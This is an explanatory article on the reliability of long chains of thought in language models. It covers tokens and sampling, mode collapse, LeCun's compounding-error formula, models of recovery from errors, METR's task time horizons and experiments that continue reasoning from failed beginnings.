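# Mode collapse, limited context windows and the reliability of long reasoning in language models

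## How language models reason in long chains, and what can go wrong

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes a probability for every possible next piece. To produce an answer, a program picks one piece according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Since 2022 it has become common to have models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Developers now train "reasoning models" specifically to write long chains. Because a long chain depends on text the model itself has produced, later steps may build on an early error, and a fresh attempt may well go wrong in the same place.

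### Tokens, sampling and the chain of thought

The pieces of text are tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, English text averages about four characters per token, so 100 tokens make roughly 75 words. Producing text one token at a time, with each token depending on all the text before it, is autoregressive generation. For a prompt x and an output y of n tokens, the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

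p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This equation holds for any probability distribution over sequences, so it does not by itself make errors more likely. However, each later factor is conditioned on the earlier tokens. The model can write that a previous step was wrong, but that step stays in the prefix (the part of the chain already written) unless an outside program removes it.

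A decoding method chooses each token using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so in principle the same prompt gives the same output every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5 these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02; at a temperature of 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Users cannot always change the temperature. *Claude Fable 5*, a reference page from the cloud provider AWS for an Anthropic model of June 2026, lists 1 as the only temperature allowed.

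Entropy, H = −Σ p ln p summed over all options, measures how widely a distribution spreads over them. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses e^H as an effective number of options. For the three tokens above, e^H is about 1.8 at a temperature of 0.5, 2.5 at 1 and 2.8 at 2. An even split would give 3, and complete certainty would give 1.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) illustrates chain of thought with a simple problem in which three cars are in a car park and two more arrive. A model that answers directly has to produce "5" from the question alone, whereas a model that uses chain of thought restates the facts and writes 3 + 2 = 5 before answering. Its answer then depends on what it has already written, so if it had written 3 + 2 = 6, it would most likely have answered 6.

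Chains have since become far longer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers who use GPT-5.5, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response. Developers set an effort level, and the user sees the answer without the raw reasoning. Each additional token requires another run of the network, so a longer chain applies more computation to a problem. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) attributes large gains in competition mathematics and programming to this extra computation.

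### The context window

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that it can take into account at once, including the text it writes. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists what counts toward this limit in a request to one of the company's Claude models: the developer's standing instructions, every message so far, images and documents, tool definitions and results, and the model's output, including its reasoning. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise describes a single limit for input, output and reasoning tokens. The newest Claude models have a window of one million tokens, or about 750,000 English words, and can write up to 128,000 tokens in a single response.

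When the context window fills up, the response breaks off. OpenAI's reasoning models can reach this point before they produce any visible answer, and OpenAI advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start experimenting with these models.

Products differ in whether they keep a model's reasoning from one turn of a conversation to the next. Newer Claude models keep it by default, whereas Anthropic removes it from the history on older ones. The OpenAI guide describes a conversation in which the system discards the reasoning after each step, but it recommends passing the reasoning back to the model during a series of tool calls. Mistaken reasoning may therefore remain in the input for the rest of a long task, or it may be removed while the conclusion the model drew from it stays.

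### One longer chain, or more chains

Instead of lengthening one chain, a developer can sample many chains in parallel. Each starts from the same prompt and contains nothing from the others, so an error in one cannot affect another. The difficulty is then choosing among them. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether any of the samples is right and whether anyone can tell which one it is.

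Take a word problem whose correct answer is 18, and suppose that ten samples give 18 three times, 26 five times, and 14 and 20 once each. The estimated chance that a single sample is correct, pass@1, is 0.3. The chance that at least one of k samples is correct is pass@k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it from n samples, c of them correct, as

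pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible picks that contain no correct sample. Here pass@2 comes to 0.53 and pass@5 to 0.92. Coverage is the same idea applied to a whole set of problems: the share for which at least one of many samples is correct, so this problem counts as covered. Majority voting, or self-consistency, returns the most frequent answer, which is 26, and gets the problem wrong.

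Wang and colleagues introduced majority voting on the assumption that correct chains, even when they differ, agree on their final answer more often than incorrect ones do. In their tests, this held well enough to raise the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on a set of grade-school problems from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples. Majority voting fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one, as 26 is above. A verifier, which is a program or model that judges whether a step or an answer is correct, can avoid this by picking out the correct samples even when they are in the minority. Unit tests serve as verifiers for code, and proof checkers do for formal mathematics.

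The benefit of extra samples depends on how likely a single sample is to succeed. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems that Codex, an early OpenAI code model, solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per sample. If the chance per sample is p, the chance of at least one success in k independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A hundred samples make success practically certain on the first two problems but give only a 39% chance on the last. Over the full set of 164 problems, the share solved rose from 28.8% with one sample to 70.2% with a hundred. These gains required some randomness in sampling. For one of the smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

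When independent samples repeat a mistake, it is because the model gives that mistake a high probability every time it starts from the prompt. Brown and colleagues point out that a model would reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples if it gave every sequence a nonzero probability. The claim that more samples do not help can therefore only apply to numbers of samples that are practical to draw.

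### What "collapse" means

Such concentration is usually called mode collapse, a term from earlier work on generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network (the generator) turns random numbers into images while a second network tries to tell them from real ones. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) defines mode collapse as the generator learning to map several different inputs to the same output. Complete collapse was rare; more often, a generator produced many images with the same colours, or several views of one dog. The "modes" are the peaks of the distribution of real data, and a collapsed generator reproduces only some of them, as *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains. *MaskGAN* (2018) applied the term to a GAN that wrote text. Its collapse was mild, with 88.2% of four-word sequences in its short news snippets being unique, compared with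 91.9% for an ordinary language model.

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, brought the term to GPT models. It compared davinci, an OpenAI model trained only to predict text, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave very similar replies even at temperature 1, often with more than 99% of the probability on a single token. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it chose 97 most often, while davinci's choices were fairly even. After a sentence in the middle of a reply was changed, text-davinci-002 usually continued in a way that fitted the change, then drifted back to the same ending, once word for word. The post calls these endings attractors. These are hand-picked demonstrations on one model, but they show the behaviour that worries people about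 long chains.

The post first attributed mode collapse to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against human ratings of its outputs, but was later corrected because text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply to the post, defined mode collapse as a large increase in the model's confidence and a decrease in the entropy of its outputs, and found more of it in text-davinci-002 than in models that had undergone RLHF. That definition is narrower than the everyday one. Entropy over tokens can be high while variety of approach is low, since two chains of reasoning can differ in nearly every sentence and still rest on the same false assumption.

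*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) applied the term to fiction. It analysed 4,374 generated stories and found those by gpt-3.5-turbo more generic than those by its predecessors. It identified no earlier report of the effect in the literature, though the 2022 post had already described it. Newer models still show the effect. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for a random city in the world, the vast majority of answers were Valparaíso, Chile. Such collapse is rarely total, however. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined 1.1 million poems from 16 models and found heavy reliance on stock words, opening phrases and rhymes, but also a long tail of quite different poems.

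The 2022 post reports an attempt to reach that tail by raising the temperature, but 1.4 changed little and 1.9 soon produced incoherent text. Banayeeanzade and colleagues attribute such failures to the mixing of valid and invalid tokens below the few most likely ones. A higher temperature makes both kinds more likely, and the many invalid tokens soon take up much of the probability. The researchers also prove that ranking every valid token first would not be enough. If probabilities fall geometrically with rank, a model whose outputs are almost always valid can cover the equivalent of at most about 2^−m of the valid sequences, where m is the number of positions that offer a real choice. With ten such positions, that is about a thousandth. The assumptions are idealised and the matching experiments used sequences of two to four digits, so the result describes a tendency and does not provide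 an estimate for real chains of thought.

Looping happens when a model repeats the same text or steps within one chain without making progress. People sometimes call this collapse too, but it differs from mode collapse. A model can loop in one sample and not in the next, and a model with severe mode collapse may never loop. Pipis and colleagues describe a small model that had to count the eight-digit numbers divisible by 22 that use each digit from 1 to 8 once. Several times, it made the same mistake, ran into a contradiction and started the analysis again.

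"Model collapse", with an l, is different from mode collapse. It is the loss of quality and variety that occurs when developers train new models on text that earlier models generated. The two do get mentioned together. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), a study of why generated stories resemble one another, says that the growing use of synthetic training data deepened fears of mode collapse. But model collapse happens across generations of training, so it has no direct bearing on whether a given model can recover from an error.

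### The argument and the mechanisms behind it

The pessimistic argument about extra computation is that it may not correct a model's errors. A longer chain gives the model more room to reason, but each new step follows from earlier text that may already contain an error, so continuing can entrench it. New samples start afresh, but they come from the same distribution, so they can repeat the error. In the best-known version of the argument, the AI researcher Yann LeCun pictures all possible token sequences as a tree and the correct answers as a small subtree, which a model leaves and does not re-enter.

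Neither half follows from the way models generate text. The first depends on how often models achieve recovery, that is, return to a course that ends in the right answer after writing an error. The second depends on how much probability a model leaves for a different approach. Several mechanisms could make the argument true, and they call for different remedies. A fresh start gets rid of a bad prefix, for instance, but does nothing about a habit that training has put into the model. The candidates are these:

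- Small chances of error at each step multiply along the chain, so that long answers almost always contain a mistake.
- The model makes a wrong commitment, an early false assumption or choice of approach that later steps build on and do not revise.
- Reasoning gets worse as the context window fills up, even when the text in it is correct.
- The model makes more errors because its own earlier errors are in the context, a tendency known as self-conditioning.
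- The chain falls into a loop and uses up its remaining tokens there.
- Training concentrates the model's probability on a few approaches, so that separate samples share a mistake and a majority vote confirms it.

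## LeCun's tree of correct answers and the claim that errors compound

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and was long a leading scientist at Meta, makes the case against long autoregressive outputs on a single slide. In its tree of token sequences every token is a choice of branch, and e is the probability that any one token takes the model out of the smaller tree of correct answers. To produce a correct answer of n tokens, the model has to stay inside n times in a row, so

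P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

This goes to zero as n grows, however small e is. The branches of a tree never rejoin, so a sequence that has left the smaller tree cannot return to it. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) concluded that autoregressive models "are doomed" and that only "a major redesign" could fix the problem.

### How the wording changed

The argument became widely known in the spring of 2023. LeCun spoke at a New York University event that opened on 24 March with the debate *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (NYU, 2023). Three days later Gwern (2023), a pseudonymous writer on AI, objected on Twitter to the idea that errors only ever get worse. *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern*, a set of notes by bitdribble (2023) on a talk LeCun gave in May, records the strong form of the claim, that the process moves away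 from the correct answer exponentially and that current architectures offer no fix.

Some writers date the argument earlier, such as Miranda (2026), who in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* credits LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The formula does not seem to be in that paper. LeCun's main objections to language models there are that they need their input cut into tokens and that they cannot search over several interpretations of what they perceive.

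The Harvard slide, from 28 March 2024, gives the formula without any conditions. But in an interview published the same month, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun said that the exponential fall requires errors to be independent from token to token, and called this "a very strong assumption". He had added the condition to his keynote by the AI Action Summit in February 2025, as MCnad noted while disputing it in *Are LLMs Really Doomed?*. In a New York University seminar that September, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, LeCun (2025) put "assuming independence of errors" above the formula and relabelled the smaller tree a subtree. He still concluded below it that the models are doomed and the problem is not fixable.

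Fridman asked whether training on so much true text might pull a model back towards the truth. LeCun answered that developers can train a model to handle perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that the rest are too varied to cover, and that swapping a few words of a prompt into another language can turn a good answer into nonsense. This is a reason to expect errors on unfamiliar prompts, but it doesn't explain why a model would be unable to notice an error it had made on a familiar one.

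By 2026 LeCun's criticism of chain of thought had shifted to its inefficiency and limited scope. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, quotes him calling it "a very, very inefficient way of coercing autoregressive prediction systems" to approach reasoning. He made exceptions for code and mathematics, where he thinks reasoning does consist of manipulating symbols. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he adds that a pure language model does no search, and that systems which generate many candidates and have a second network pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs". By that definition, the conclusion on his slide does not apply to much of what developers now build. He is still critical of the technology, however. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he told an audience in April that "AI sucks" and that fluent language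 fools people into thinking the systems are smart. He is also executive chairman of AMI Labs, a company that builds the alternative he recommends.

### What the slide leaves out

The slide is about neither mode collapse nor context windows. LeCun uses the word "collapse" in his lectures, but for a fault in the architectures he favours. As he explains to Manyika, a network that should summarise its input may learn to ignore it and always produce the same output. The formula uses the same e for the tenth token and the ten-thousandth, so it has no term for how much text the model has to take into account.

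The formula also doesn't imply that new samples repeat old mistakes. If e is 1%, a chain of 100 tokens stays correct 37% of the time, and if ten such chains fail independently, the chance that at least one is correct is 99%. At 1,000 tokens, each chain has only about a 0.00004 chance of being correct, and it would take some 16,000 independent chains to have an even chance of at least one success. Generating that many chains takes a lot of computation, but each additional chain still raises the chance of a correct answer.

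The wider argument therefore adds to LeCun's formula the claims that continuing a chain entrenches its errors and that fresh samples repeat them. If a longer context also raises the error rate e, the probability of success falls faster along the chain than the formula predicts.

### What the formula predicts

The chance of success, (1 − e)^n, halves after n = −ln 2 / ln(1 − e) tokens, or about ln 2 / e when e is small. This half-life is 69 tokens at e = 1%, which is less than a paragraph, and 693 tokens at e = 0.1%.

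More generally, let p be the chance that a step is right and s the success rate that a user requires. The longest chain that meets the requirement has H steps, where p^H = s, so

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

The feasible length of a reasoning chain is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of each step. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% would add only 0.9 percentage points to the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible chain about ten times as long. Halving the error rate doubles the feasible length, so if developers keep halving the error rate at regular intervals, the feasible length grows exponentially.

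The table also shows how much the maximum chain length depends on the success rate a user requires. At 99.9% accuracy per step, a chain that succeeds half the time can be nearly 700 steps long, while one that succeeds 99 times in 100 can be only ten steps long. A "step" must also mean the same thing throughout, because a 20-token step is only 82% reliable if each token is 99% reliable.

The formula is somewhat hard to reconcile with the length of current reasoning chains. For a model to have an even chance of producing 20,000 reasoning tokens without an error, e must be about 0.000035, or one error in 29,000 tokens. For a response of 128,000 tokens, the most that the newest Claude models can write, e must be about one in 185,000. Models that succeed at such lengths must either make very few errors that matter or correct many of those they make.

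### Constant error, independence and no way back

According to Miranda, the formula assumes that e is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from an error. The claim that errors compound depends on some of these assumptions much more than on others.

A constant e is unrealistic. The second half of a long word is nearly certain once the first half is there, but the choice of a method for a proof is not. In a LessWrong discussion of LeCun's argument, one commenter described a chess rank to a small ChatGPT model and asked where the white rook was. The model was right one time in ten when the description used "3 empty squares on a8 b8 c8", and six times in ten when it used "three empty squares". The test was informal, but such a large difference from a trivial change in wording is hard to reconcile with a fixed error rate. The reliability of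 a long chain depends on whether e falls as the chain goes on. If the error rate at token t were 0.01/t, a chain of 10,000 tokens would still be free of errors about 91% of the time.

Independence, the assumption that LeCun singles out, matters less than it seems to. Let e_t be the chance of leaving the correct region at token t, given that the model has stayed inside until then. The chance of staying inside throughout is then exactly

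(1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

whatever the dependence between tokens. It is the same product rule that gives the probability of a whole text. Trouble comes from using an average error rate in its place. Suppose that a model makes no errors on half of its problems and errs on 2% of tokens in the other half. The average is 1%, for which the formula predicts 37% success at 100 tokens and almost none at 1,000. The true figures are 57% and 50%, because the errors fall on the same problems. Averages over a mixed benchmark can therefore decline slowly even when every hard problem in it obeys LeCun's formula.

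That leaves recovery. Miranda suggests comparing the formula with a model in which the chain is always in one of two states, on course or off course. At each step a chain that is on course goes off with probability e, and a chain that is off course comes back with probability r. Write P(n) for the chance of being on course after n steps. A chain is on course at the next step if it was on course and stayed there, or was off course and returned:

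P(n + 1) = (1 − e) P(n) + r (1 − P(n)) = r + (1 − e − r) P(n)

The value that this rule leaves unchanged is r/(e + r). Every step multiplies the distance from that value by 1 − e − r, and the chain starts on course, so P(0) = 1. Hence

P(n) = r/(e + r) + (e/(e + r)) (1 − e − r)^n

With r = 0, this reduces to LeCun's formula. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the curve levels off near 0.91, almost reaching that value within 50 steps. LeCun's formula with the same e gives 0.00004 after 1,000 steps. The value where the curve levels off depends on the ratio of r to e. It is 0.5 when the two are equal, and 0.09 when e is 0.01 and r is only 0.001.

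This model favors the optimistic view because it assumes that every error is equally easy to correct. If one error in a hundred is permanent instead, the chance of success no longer levels off but halves about every 7,600 tokens. That is much slower than halving every 69 tokens, but the decline is still exponential. In the long run, the rate of permanent errors determines how far a chain can go, and correctable errors hardly matter.

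Branches of the tree never rejoin, so whether a chain can recover from an error depends on what counts as correct. Consider a chain that contains the step 3 + 2 = 6, then a remark that this is wrong, then 3 + 2 = 5 and the right answer. If every step has to be right, the chain permanently left the region of correct answers at the 6. If only the final answer counts, it never left, because the 6 was part of a sequence that ends correctly. Almost no prefix is then strictly outside the region, since a model could always write that everything so far was a mistake and begin again. The important quantity is the probability of such a correction, which r measures. Requiring every step to be right is appropriate for a proof or a legal text that someone will use as it stands, but too strict for reasoning that nobody reads on the way to an answer.

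Miranda expects recovery to be most visible where a verifier can reject a bad step and have the model try again. Miranda also proposes fitting both curves to data on success and length, but gives no results.

### Imitation, and whether it can teach recovery

The LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* and its comments debate why e should be permanent. The fullest defence of LeCun comes from a user called Razied, who argues that a language model learns to continue text written by people and treats whatever is in its context as such text. As the model generates, its own output fills more of the context, and that output differs slightly from anything in its training data. Razied's example is chess commentary. A model writes that the queen was captured when it was not, a mistake that chess books do not make. It then continues as if the statement were true, moves further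 from its training data, and ends up producing nonsense.

The same problem is well known in robots and other agents that learn by copying an expert. The expert's demonstrations include few of the bad positions that a learner gets into, so the learner never learns to recover from them. A method called DAgger addresses this by collecting expert corrections for the situations the learner itself reaches. Razied thought the equivalent for language would be a dataset of model errors and their corrections, many times larger than the internet. But Razied also conceded that autoregression was not to blame, because a model trained on enough corrections of its own mistakes would stay coherent for a long time.

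The post replies that the collection might not need to be so large. It would be enough for a model to learn to correct small deviations, because it would then stop mistakes as they appeared. Human language also describes thinking, not only facts, so a model could perhaps learn the general habit of correcting itself from a limited amount of text. The post calls this speculative.

Gwern objected more bluntly that LeCun is wrong because "inner monologue works", using an earlier name for chain of thought. A model can write down a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one. Its probability of error then rises and falls again, which cannot happen if error only accumulates. This refutes the claim that a wrong chain can never recover, but it does not show how often chains do recover. Recovery is possible even with a small r, which would leave most long chains wrong.

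Razied answered by distinguishing factual errors from text that a human would be unlikely to write. Let p be the distribution of human text and q the model's. A typical human text of n tokens has a probability of about exp(−n H(p)) under p, where H is the entropy per token. A typical text from the model has a probability of about exp(−n [D(q‖p) + H(q)]) under p, where D measures how far q departs from p. If the sum in brackets exceeds H(p), the model's texts become exponentially improbable as human texts as they get longer, so the longer the model writes, the further it must generalise beyond its training data.

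The post's author accepted the algebra but not the conclusion, arguing that nearly any two distributions over long sequences diverge in this way and that a model should be judged by whether each next step makes sense given the text so far. On this view, a good imitator of one person would be a new individual rather than a copy.

Razied's derivation also assumes that the sum in brackets is larger than H(p). This need not be true, though neither side raised the point. A model that keeps to the most likely continuations, as one with severe mode collapse does, can produce text that is more probable under the human distribution than typical human writing but may still be wrong. The probability of a text under the human distribution is therefore a poor guide to its correctness, whether that probability is high or low.

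Within days Razied had become "less and less convinced" that the models were doomed, and suggested that each ability breaks down at its own length. Grammar might never break down, because the internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct text. Abilities for which people do their thinking in private, such as writing scientific papers, would suffer most. Razied also had GPT-4 play a game against a chess program. GPT-4 made sound, legal moves for far longer than its predecessor, then lost track of the board and suggested three illegal moves.

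The dispute took place when language models were trained mainly by imitation. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers (RLVR) instead has the model write its own chains of reasoning, mistakes included, and rewards those that reach a correct answer. This gives the model much of the experience that Razied considered impossible to collect, at least in mathematics and programming, which are also the two fields LeCun exempts.

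### How success falls with length

LeCun's slide cites one empirical work, *Faith and Fate* by Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023). *Faith and Fate* tested GPT-4 and earlier models on problems with many dependent steps, such as multiplying long numbers and solving logic puzzles about who lives in which house. It represented each problem as a graph whose nodes are intermediate results, and found that accuracy dropped towards zero as the graphs grew. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and almost always failed on much longer ones. The paper also derives an exponential decline in accuracy by assuming that a wrong intermediate result seldom leads back to a right one. That assumption suits these tasks, because one wrong digit in a long multiplication normally spoils the product unless the model goes back to check it. The models also predate training for long reasoning,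 so the results are poor evidence of how often current models go back to check their work.

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, re-examined this and other results that people cite for exponential decay. They conclude that success in these studies falls as the task's structure grows, for example when the graph is larger or there are more facts to combine, and not with the number of tokens as such. Other long-context benchmarks show gentler declines, or a plateau followed by a drop. The distinction between task structure and token count is sound, because a chain can grow by thousands of tokens of explanation without adding one operation that the answer depends on. But if a harder task has more operations that all have to be right, the formula still applies, with operations in place of tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues accept this, and say that reliability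 remains hard wherever the number of difficult decisions grows with the task.

The same lead author had earlier proposed a replacement for LeCun's formula. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide the n tokens of a text into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge, and the rest, which nearby words largely determine:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

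They put the share of key tokens at 5% to 10%. Their main support is a measurement by other researchers, who compared how well a model predicts each token with a long context and with a short one. The long context made a marked difference for about 9% of tokens. Perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on those tokens had a correlation of −0.96 with performance on long-context tasks, while perplexity on the other 91% was almost unrelated to performance.

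The claim that some tokens matter far more than others is convincing, but it does not imply a gentler decay. Suppose that k is always 9% of n, that each key token has a 5% chance of error and that the other tokens have none. The chance of success at 1,000 tokens is then 1%, and the curve is the same as for a uniform error rate of 0.46% per token. The decay becomes gentler only if k grows more slowly than n. If k stopped at 20, for example, the chance of success would stay at 36% however long the text became. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that k does grow more slowly, but they also describe the ratio of k to n as small and stable, which means that k grows in proportion to n. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

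They also argue that the success of majority voting counts against LeCun, since uniformly compounding errors would make every sample fail. That does not follow either. If every chain obeys LeCun's formula exactly and 37% reach the right answer, that answer still wins the vote when the other chains scatter over many wrong ones. A version of LeCun's worry also remains in their model, where an error on a key token is a jump to a different region of meaning, after which the text stays fluent and consistent with the wrong choice.

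*The Architecture of Errors* also claims that there are only a few kinds of failure. Within a bounded job such as reviewing contracts, a small catalogue of recurring errors would cover most cases, and developers could fix them one by one, for example with a code interpreter for arithmetic or a decoder that permits only valid formats. The paper states that two error types account for 86% of failures on HumanEval, the programming problems that Chen and colleagues gave Codex. But one of the two is AssertionError, which in such a test usually means only that the program ran and gave a wrong result. Almost any mistake in reasoning can cause this error, so we can infer little from the figure about how many different mistakes the models made.

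The closest match to LeCun's curve comes from work on AI agents. The evaluation organisation METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. In METR's original study (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), this "time horizon" was about 50 minutes for the best model then available, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) showed that these data fit well with a constant hazard rate, meaning that the agent has the same chance of failing for each further minute a person would need. This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. For a horizon of 50 minutes, the hazard rate is about 1.4% per minute, and it halves each time the horizon doubles.

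On Ord's reading, which assumes a constant hazard, a model with a 50-minute horizon succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 16 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of up to 43 seconds. Ord suggests that longer tasks contain more subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task, but leaves open whether the pattern holds for other kinds of task.

The shape of the curve is less certain than the fit might suggest. METR itself fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length, and that curve has a much longer tail. For a task eight times as long as the horizon, a constant hazard predicts success 0.4% of the time, while a logistic curve with a typical slope can give around 11%. The two curves are nearly the same between a third of the horizon and the horizon itself, so telling them apart takes many attempts at very long tasks. The hazard is also measured per minute of human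 work, and an agent may write a few hundred tokens or many thousands to do the same minute of work.

Still, neither curve levels off like the two-state model's curve does when every error can be repaired. Agents can run their code, read the error messages and try again, but their success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer. One explanation is that long tasks require abilities the model lacks. Another is that some errors are permanent in practice, because the model builds on them and does not go back. Researchers cannot separate these explanations using success rates alone. They have to put a known error into a chain that the model could otherwise complete, and see whether it recovers.

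## How an early wrong step holds the rest of the chain

Several groups of researchers have taken the beginning of a chain that ended in a wrong answer, had the same model write the rest several times, and compared its accuracy with its accuracy when given only the question. Models do clearly worse from such beginnings, though they still get a fair share of the answers right. The usual explanation is that the model committed to a wrong step early in the chain. Most remedies either delete the text containing that step or show the model other reasoning without it.

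### Why checking can miss the mistake

*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a geometry problem on which a model wrongly assumed, about a dozen paragraphs into its reasoning, that the corners of a polygon all lay on one circle. Once that assumption is in the text, theorems about circles seem to apply, and a step that uses one is a sensible continuation. The algebra that follows may well be correct, in which case checking it would not reveal the mistake. The model would have to question the assumption itself, on which many paragraphs now depend.

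*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) expresses this as a simple model. Given a question q, the language model first draws a hypothesis h₀, then writes each piece of reasoning Rₜ according to

P(Rₜ | q, h₀, R₁, …, Rₜ₋₁)

Text that agrees with h₀ is more probable under this distribution than text that contradicts it, so later steps usually build on h₀ and rarely compare it with other hypotheses. But small chances of recovery can add up over a long chain. If each paragraph has a 1% chance of including a challenge to h₀, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the next 100 will. At 0.1% per paragraph, the chance is under 10%. The formula explains why recovery is unlikely at any given moment, but the recovery rate r has to be measured.

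Models often check their work at length. In the failed chains that Chen, Yu and colleagues studied, the model sometimes expressed doubt about the assumption without correcting it, sometimes proposed a new method that still relied on it, and sometimes tested a consequence of it and missed the flaw. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) offers a reason. It divides successful self-corrections into reactive ones, which follow a visible problem such as a contradiction or a failed check, and proactive ones, in which the model questions a step although nothing has visibly gone wrong. Only a proactive correction can catch a false assumption that leads to no contradiction, yet most corrections were reactive. Proactive ones were largely absent in ordinary language models but appeared consistently in reasoning models.

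*Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) found substantially more logical flaws in chains where the model was confident of its answer early than in chains where its confidence grew gradually. Larger pretrained models were more prone to early confidence, even before any reinforcement learning, so scale does not obviously help with this problem.

### Starting from a failed beginning

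*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) introduced a remedy called LeaP and motivated it with a test of how well models recover from a bad start. The researchers generated 32 chains for each question in AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems for strong secondary-school students. They used QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and several smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning trained to imitate chains written by that much larger model. For each model, they picked ten questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and took one failed chain per question. They kept the first 15% of the chain's tokens and had the model continue from there 16 times. Accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points lower than on the same questions without a fixed beginning, an effect the researchers call the "prefix dominance trap". Ten beginnings per model are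 too few to estimate the size of the drop precisely, but it appeared in every model.

In *ParaThinker*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) tested how accuracy changes with the length of a failed chain's beginning, using the same 30 problems and one model, the 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1. They kept the first 0, 100, 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 tokens of the model's failed chains and sampled 16 continuations of each. Accuracy fell as the beginning got longer. Wen and colleagues call this "tunnel vision" and describe the model as irreversibly committed by its first tokens. The experiment does not establish that the commitment is irreversible, because the success rate can fall even if the model often recovers.

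Some decline is also unavoidable. Let p be the chance that a model solves a question from scratch. Let A⁺ be its average accuracy when it continues from the beginnings of its successful chains, and A⁻ its average accuracy from the beginnings of its failed ones. Every fresh attempt passes through a beginning of one kind or the other, so

p = p A⁺ + (1 − p) A⁻

If successful beginnings raise the accuracy above p, failed ones must lower it. When the beginning includes the final answer, A⁺ is 1 and A⁻ is 0. A⁻ therefore has to fall to zero by the end of the chain, even for a model that is excellent at correcting itself, so the important measurement is how early it falls.

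Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, tested the 1.5-billion-parameter distillation with both failed and successful beginnings. Starting from scratch, it was correct in 50.3% of attempts at 131 questions. This fell to 38.3% when it was given the first 30% of a failed chain and rose to 70.3% with the first 30% of a successful one. The beginning therefore partly settled the outcome, but the model still often reached the opposite result. In the LeaP experiment, the 14-billion-parameter distillation failed about a quarter of the time even when given the first 15% of a correct chain.

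### Where the errors begin

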